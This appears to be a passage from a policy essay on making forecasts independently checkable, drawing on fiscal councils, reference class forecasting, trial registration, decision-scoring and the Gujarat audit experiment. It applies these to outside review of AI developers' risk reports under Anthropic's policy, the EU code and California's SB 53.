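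A reviewer paid by the developer is an insider by the definition used for other forecasters, as QinetiQ was in the Nimrod case. AISI avoids that problem because it has government funding, but it relies on voluntary partnerships with developers and helps them improve the safeguards it tests.

A few organisations do much of the reviewing. METR has reviewed reports by Anthropic, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using the same reviewer makes the companies easier to compare, but anything METR overlooks could affect all four assessments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it. METR did review the report's misalignment section.

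Outside reviewers may also share the developers' assumptions. Both groups usually measure what a model can do by giving it tasks, and both may stop the tests too early. AISI reported in 2026 that models achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, and that standard tests limit how much they can use. If a developer and a reviewer both set the limit too low to reveal a dangerous ability, they will wrongly agree that the model lacks it.

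## Independent checks: designs and evidence that they work

A reviewer who shares a developer's assumptions will miss the same dangers. Governments faced this problem when planning budgets and railways long before AI companies did, and the remedies they tried address different sources of error.

### Moving the forecast to another body

A *fiscal council* is a public body, independent of the finance ministry, that makes or checks the forecasts behind a government's budget. Britain created one in 2010, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Before then, the Treasury made the forecast, and its head, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, made the final decisions on it. Now a committee of three outsiders decides the forecast, and the Chancellor bases the budget on it. The OBR also checks the government's estimate of what each new tax or spending measure will raise or cost.

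This removes much of the motive to bias a forecast, since the OBR gains nothing when a budget looks affordable. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, because officials in the tax authority and other government departments still produce most of the detailed estimates of a measure's effect. The OBR questions these estimates and then endorses or rejects them. It must also take the government's stated policy as given, and the law forbids it to examine alternatives, so outsiders can't compare its forecast for the budget with its forecast for a different one.

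Because the OBR must base its forecasts on stated policy, it had to count revenue from fuel tax rises that never happened. British governments kept announcing that the tax would rise with inflation, but ministers cancelled the rise every year for well over a decade. The OBR could foresee this delivery error but was not free to correct it.

Cross-country evidence suggests that fiscal councils improve budget forecasts. Frankel and Schreger (2013) reported that official budget forecasts were less biased in euro countries where an independent institution made them. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) used an IMF database of fiscal councils and found that countries with one had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, though they called their evidence tentative. A government that already wants honest figures is more likely to set up a council, so some of the difference may have existed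 before the council did.

The OBR's own productivity forecasts were too optimistic for years. In 2010 it expected growth in output per hour to return to roughly its rate before the financial crisis, about 2% a year. That didn't happen, but the OBR kept forecasting a recovery until it made a large downward revision in 2017. In November 2025 it lowered its estimate of the underlying growth rate again, by 0.3 percentage points to 1%. An error of 0.3 points a year adds up to 1.5% of output after five years. By Frankel's rule of thumb, that would worsen the budget balance by about 0.75% of GDP.

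This was mainly a baseline error, and it made the government's plans look more affordable than they were. The forecasters who made it didn't run the policy and had no budget to defend, so it is also evidence that forecasters can stay too optimistic for years even when they don't control the policy.

A council lasts only as long as governments tolerate it. In 2010, Hungary's government removed its council's staff and most of the council's funding, less than two years after the council began work. In September 2022, British ministers announced large tax cuts without letting the OBR publish a forecast, and the price of government bonds fell sharply. The lack of a forecast may have worried investors, though the tax cuts alone could have alarmed them. Under a 2024 law, the OBR can publish its own assessment if ministers announce large measures without requesting one.

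### Correcting a plan with the record of similar ones

*Reference class forecasting* predicts a project's result from the record of similar finished projects instead of from its own plan. It turns Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a procedure. The analyst picks a class of past projects, lists how far each exceeded its estimate, decides what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and adds the percentage that would have kept overruns down to that chance in the past. This percentage is called an uplift. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated these for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004:

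| Acceptable chance of an overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

Planners in Edinburgh used the method that year on a proposed tram line. They had estimated a base cost of £255 million and had already added about 25% for surprises, for a total of £320 million. Under the rail uplifts, they needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of avoiding an overrun and £400 million for an 80% chance. By those figures, the line was more likely than not to exceed the planners' £320 million. Nobody can check whether £400 million was right, because the city never built the line as proposed. In 2014 it opened a tram line that combined parts of two planned routes and cost £776 million.

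The Treasury has its own uplifts, based on a study of 50 large public projects. For unusual civil engineering, planners start by adding 66% to the basic cost and may reduce this uplift as they deal with the usual causes of overruns. If a project has a basic cost of £100 million and its planners show that they have dealt with 40% of those causes, the uplift falls to about 40% and the estimate falls from £166 million to £140 million. But this brings back the problem the uplift was meant to solve, because the planners are now estimating how well their own precautions work.

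An uplift corrects average optimism whatever its source, including the optimizer's curse, because the finished projects in the reference class were themselves selected. But it doesn't improve the selection. In the example of ten proposals that would each cost 100, honest estimators put five at 80 and five at 120. Adding 25% to every estimate raises the five low estimates to 100, the true cost, and the five high ones to 150, so the ministry still picks the same five proposals.

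Promoters can also learn to offset the correction. A promoter who knows that the Treasury will add 40% and wants a final figure of 100 can submit a basic estimate of 71. And if managers treat the estimate as a budget, as Eliasson observed in Sweden, a larger estimate may increase spending.

The best evidence for reference class forecasting concerns its accuracy. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it on real projects with two standard techniques, one that simulates many possible outcomes and one that extrapolates from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and completion time. Before-and-after comparisons of overruns are harder to interpret. If a railway costs 140, raising its estimate from 100 to 140 eliminates a 40% overrun without saving any money.

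Even generous allowances can be too small for the biggest projects. In 2013 the British government budgeted £42.6 billion for High Speed 2, a railway from London to the north of England. That included £14.4 billion for contingencies, which added about half to the basic estimate. By early 2024 the company building it expected the section from London to Birmingham alone to cost £49 billion to £57 billion. The first figure is in 2011 prices and the second in 2019 prices, but inflation explains only part of the increase.

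### Registering trials and publishing all of them

A randomised trial measures an action's effect directly, but the people who run it can still choose which results to report. Registration limits that choice by having researchers publicly record, before they collect data, which outcome they will measure, on how many people, and how they will analyse it. If an outsider then does the analysis and the funder publishes every result, the developer can't leave out a failed trial or pick the outcome that improved.

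Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined how results changed after heart research adopted registration, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register the trial and its main outcome first, only 2 did. Registration may not account for the whole drop, because ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which left new treatments less room to help.

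Registration works only if someone compares the paper with the register. A team led by Ben Goldacre, a British doctor and researcher, did that for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. The team thought 58 of them needed a correction because the authors had left out registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, pays for trials of school programmes, appoints evaluators who didn't develop the programmes, and publishes the results. Nevill reports in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that it had spent more than £110 million on evaluations of 190 programmes, 150 of them randomised trials. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) analysed 82 of the EEF's trials and 59 from a similar American funder, with 1.2 million pupils in all.

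The average programme raised attainment by 0.06 standard deviations. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means a randomly chosen pupil from the programme would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the comparison group 51.7% of the time. People presumably proposed these programmes because they expected a larger effect.

The trials were also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that averaged 0.30 standard deviations wide. A typical estimate of 0.06 was therefore compatible with anything from −0.09 to 0.21. A trial this imprecise couldn't detect the usual gap between developers' estimates and independent ones. A typical trial would need roughly 13 times as many pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06, because its standard error would have to be about 3.6 times smaller. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40% of the estimates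 uninformative, meaning that they could not show whether the programme worked.

A registered trial can correct an inflated estimate and still leave a school unsure what to buy. It also measures the programme as the trial schools delivered it, so it provides little evidence about its effect in schools that deliver it worse.

### Scoring forecasts that decide the action

Scoring forecasters against outcomes seems simpler than running a trial. The Bank of England's evaluation reports do this for inflation. A common method gives a forecast probability p a score of

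1 − (o − p)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the average score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest when p equals q. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore report an honest probability.

That stops being true when the forecast decides what happens. Suppose a ministry asks an adviser how likely each of two programmes is to succeed, and adopts the one with the higher forecast. Programme A has a 10% chance of success and programme B has a 60% chance. An adviser who prefers A can report 10% for A and 5% for B. The ministry then adopts A, which probably fails, as forecast. Because it never tries B, nobody can score the false forecast for B.

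An adviser paid for accuracy would steer the ministry to A, the worse programme, even with no other reason to prefer it. An honest forecast leads the ministry to adopt B and scores 0.76 on average. Disparaging B leads it to adopt A and scores 0.91, because A's failure is easier to predict.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010 for a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. Yiling Chen and colleagues later showed that honest reporting can be the best strategy if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, however small, and weights the scores accordingly. If the ministry chooses option i with probability πᵢ, it divides the score for that option by πᵢ. The average total is then

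π_A × S_A/π_A + π_B × S_B/π_B = S_A + S_B

where S_A and S_B are the average scores the two forecasts would earn if the ministry always tried both options. The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't improve the total by steering the choice. If the ministry adopts the favourite 95% of the time and the other programme 5% of the time, an honest adviser averages 0.91 + 0.76 = 1.67. One who reports 5% for B averages about 1.37.

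In the example, the method requires the ministry to adopt the programme it thinks is worse one time in 20, which lowers the chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. Scores for the less favoured programme are also multiplied by 20, so an adviser's pay can depend mostly on luck. Cutting the probability of this random choice to 1% would reduce the loss to half a percentage point but multiply those scores by 100.

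The reward for scoring well must also outweigh whatever the adviser gains from A. The effective lie that loses the fewest points is to report about 35% for both programmes, with A just ahead. That lowers the average score by 0.25² for each programme, or 0.125 in total, and raises the chance that the ministry adopts A from 5% to 95%. A contractor who would earn £1 million from A would therefore lie unless each point of score was worth more than £7.2 million (£1 million × 0.9/0.125). Finding an adviser with no stake in A will usually be cheaper than paying an interested one enough to be honest.

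Decision-makers also can't always choose at random. A central bank would struggle to defend a random interest rate, and a company that thinks a model is dangerous shouldn't release it one time in 20 to test that belief. Random choice is easier to accept for small pilots, or for deciding which of a forecaster's many predictions to test. For example, a developer could forecast the results of 200 attacks on its safeguards, and a reviewer could pick 20 of them at random to carry out. Because the forecasts don't affect which attacks the reviewer runs, ordinary scoring works again.

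### Who chooses and pays the checker

All of these designs need a checker, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who hires the checker. Factories there had to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of several hundred factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

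Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories polluted less. This is unusually strong evidence that independence can improve both the accuracy of reports and the behavior being reported. The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't establish which change mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

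### The rules for reviewing AI risk reports

AI developers still mostly choose their own reviewers. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company selects reviewers after consulting its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the choice. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not be close to anyone who works there. The company also promises to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and firms like it.

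Payment is less direct than in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, although AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Donations can create ties too. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It took nothing from the companies and gives funders no control over its findings, but it could lose more than a third of its income if it angered both groups of employees.

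Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. GovAI calls that threshold a very high bar. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review in any other case.

The threshold is open to interpretation. It concerns AI capabilities improving at twice the expected rate, plausibly because AI does much of the research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a doubled rate means 81 times as much. In July, Anthropic specified that progress must actually speed up. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools only kept it steady. They would have doubled progress compared with the baseline, but the company would not count the threshold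 as met, because such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the announcement was about where the research is heading and the earlier judgement was about one model. But the rule on mandatory review refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so the company can declare the threshold met and still have no released model that triggers the review. In its favour, the company made the announcement before its current models required it.

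An outside review also tends to arrive late. Anthropic's executives approve a risk report and any release plans, then pass the report to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so they may be criticising a decision the company has already carried out. Anthropic wants to move the outside review ahead of the board's. Outside reviewers never vote on a report, and the board and trust must approve one only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create.

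Evaluators' access has improved most. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and internal tools similar to those its own risk staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still demand redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them.

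Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's earlier review, which relied only on the August risk report. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Readers therefore get a better-informed verdict but have to take more of it on trust.

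Public rules differ from Anthropic's mainly in who receives the information and who can act on it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

| | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53, as enacted |
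|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Review of the risk report, compulsory in narrow cases | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions | None required, but the developer must disclose any it used |
| Who selects | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The developer | The developer |
| Timing | After executives approve the report | Normally before release | Disclosure by the time of release |
| Who sees the result | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | The public, with redactions |
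| Who can stop a release | Anthropic's executives, and sometimes its board and trust | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Nobody under this law, though the state can seek fines |

The exceptions in the EU code are broad. A developer can skip outside testers if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it looks for qualified testers and can't find any. In the second case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The outside tests required by the code are also tests of the model, so they would not necessarily expose a weak argument about how the company uses it internally. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers, including by restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal, which no reviewer can do.

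New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, broadly follows California's approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Its main duties start in January 2027. Both states rely on publication, which works only if readers can tell from a report whether the company was wrong.

### A template that evidence can refute

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against rushing to audit AI companies when they don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could verify or falsify. A developer can partly address this by stating each part of its forecast separately, with a result that would prove that part wrong. The template below does this, with illustrative figures, for filters meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons.

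| Part | Stated in advance | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Without filters, at most 5% of volunteers with basic training can complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task | 11 or more of 100 volunteers complete it |
| Coverage | This list contains every route by which anyone can use the model | A reviewer finds a route that isn't on it |
| Delivery | The filters run on at least 99.9% of traffic on every listed route | Logs show a lower share on any route, or a daily test message that should trigger the filters does not |
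| Efficacy | Where the filters run, they stop at least 99% of attacks | 4 or more of 100 attacks succeed, using testers the developer did not choose |

The limit in the last row balances the risk of failing good filters against the risk of passing weak ones. If attacks succeed independently of one another, filters that really stop 99% of attacks would fail this test about 2% of the time, while filters that stop only 95% would fail it about 74% of the time. Running more attacks would catch more of the weak filters.

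In practice, the coverage check has to come before the delivery check. A daily test message on the contractors' platforms would have shown within a day that Anthropic's filters were off, but those platforms weren't on the list, so nobody would have sent one.

The same rows work for an insulation programme. The agency would state how much gas the homes use now, which homes and fuels its forecast includes, how many homes its contractors will treat properly, and how much gas each treated home will save. Meter readings, inspections and a randomised comparison group could then refute each claim separately. In Michigan, meter readings alone would have shown the overestimate of gas use before anyone installed insulation.
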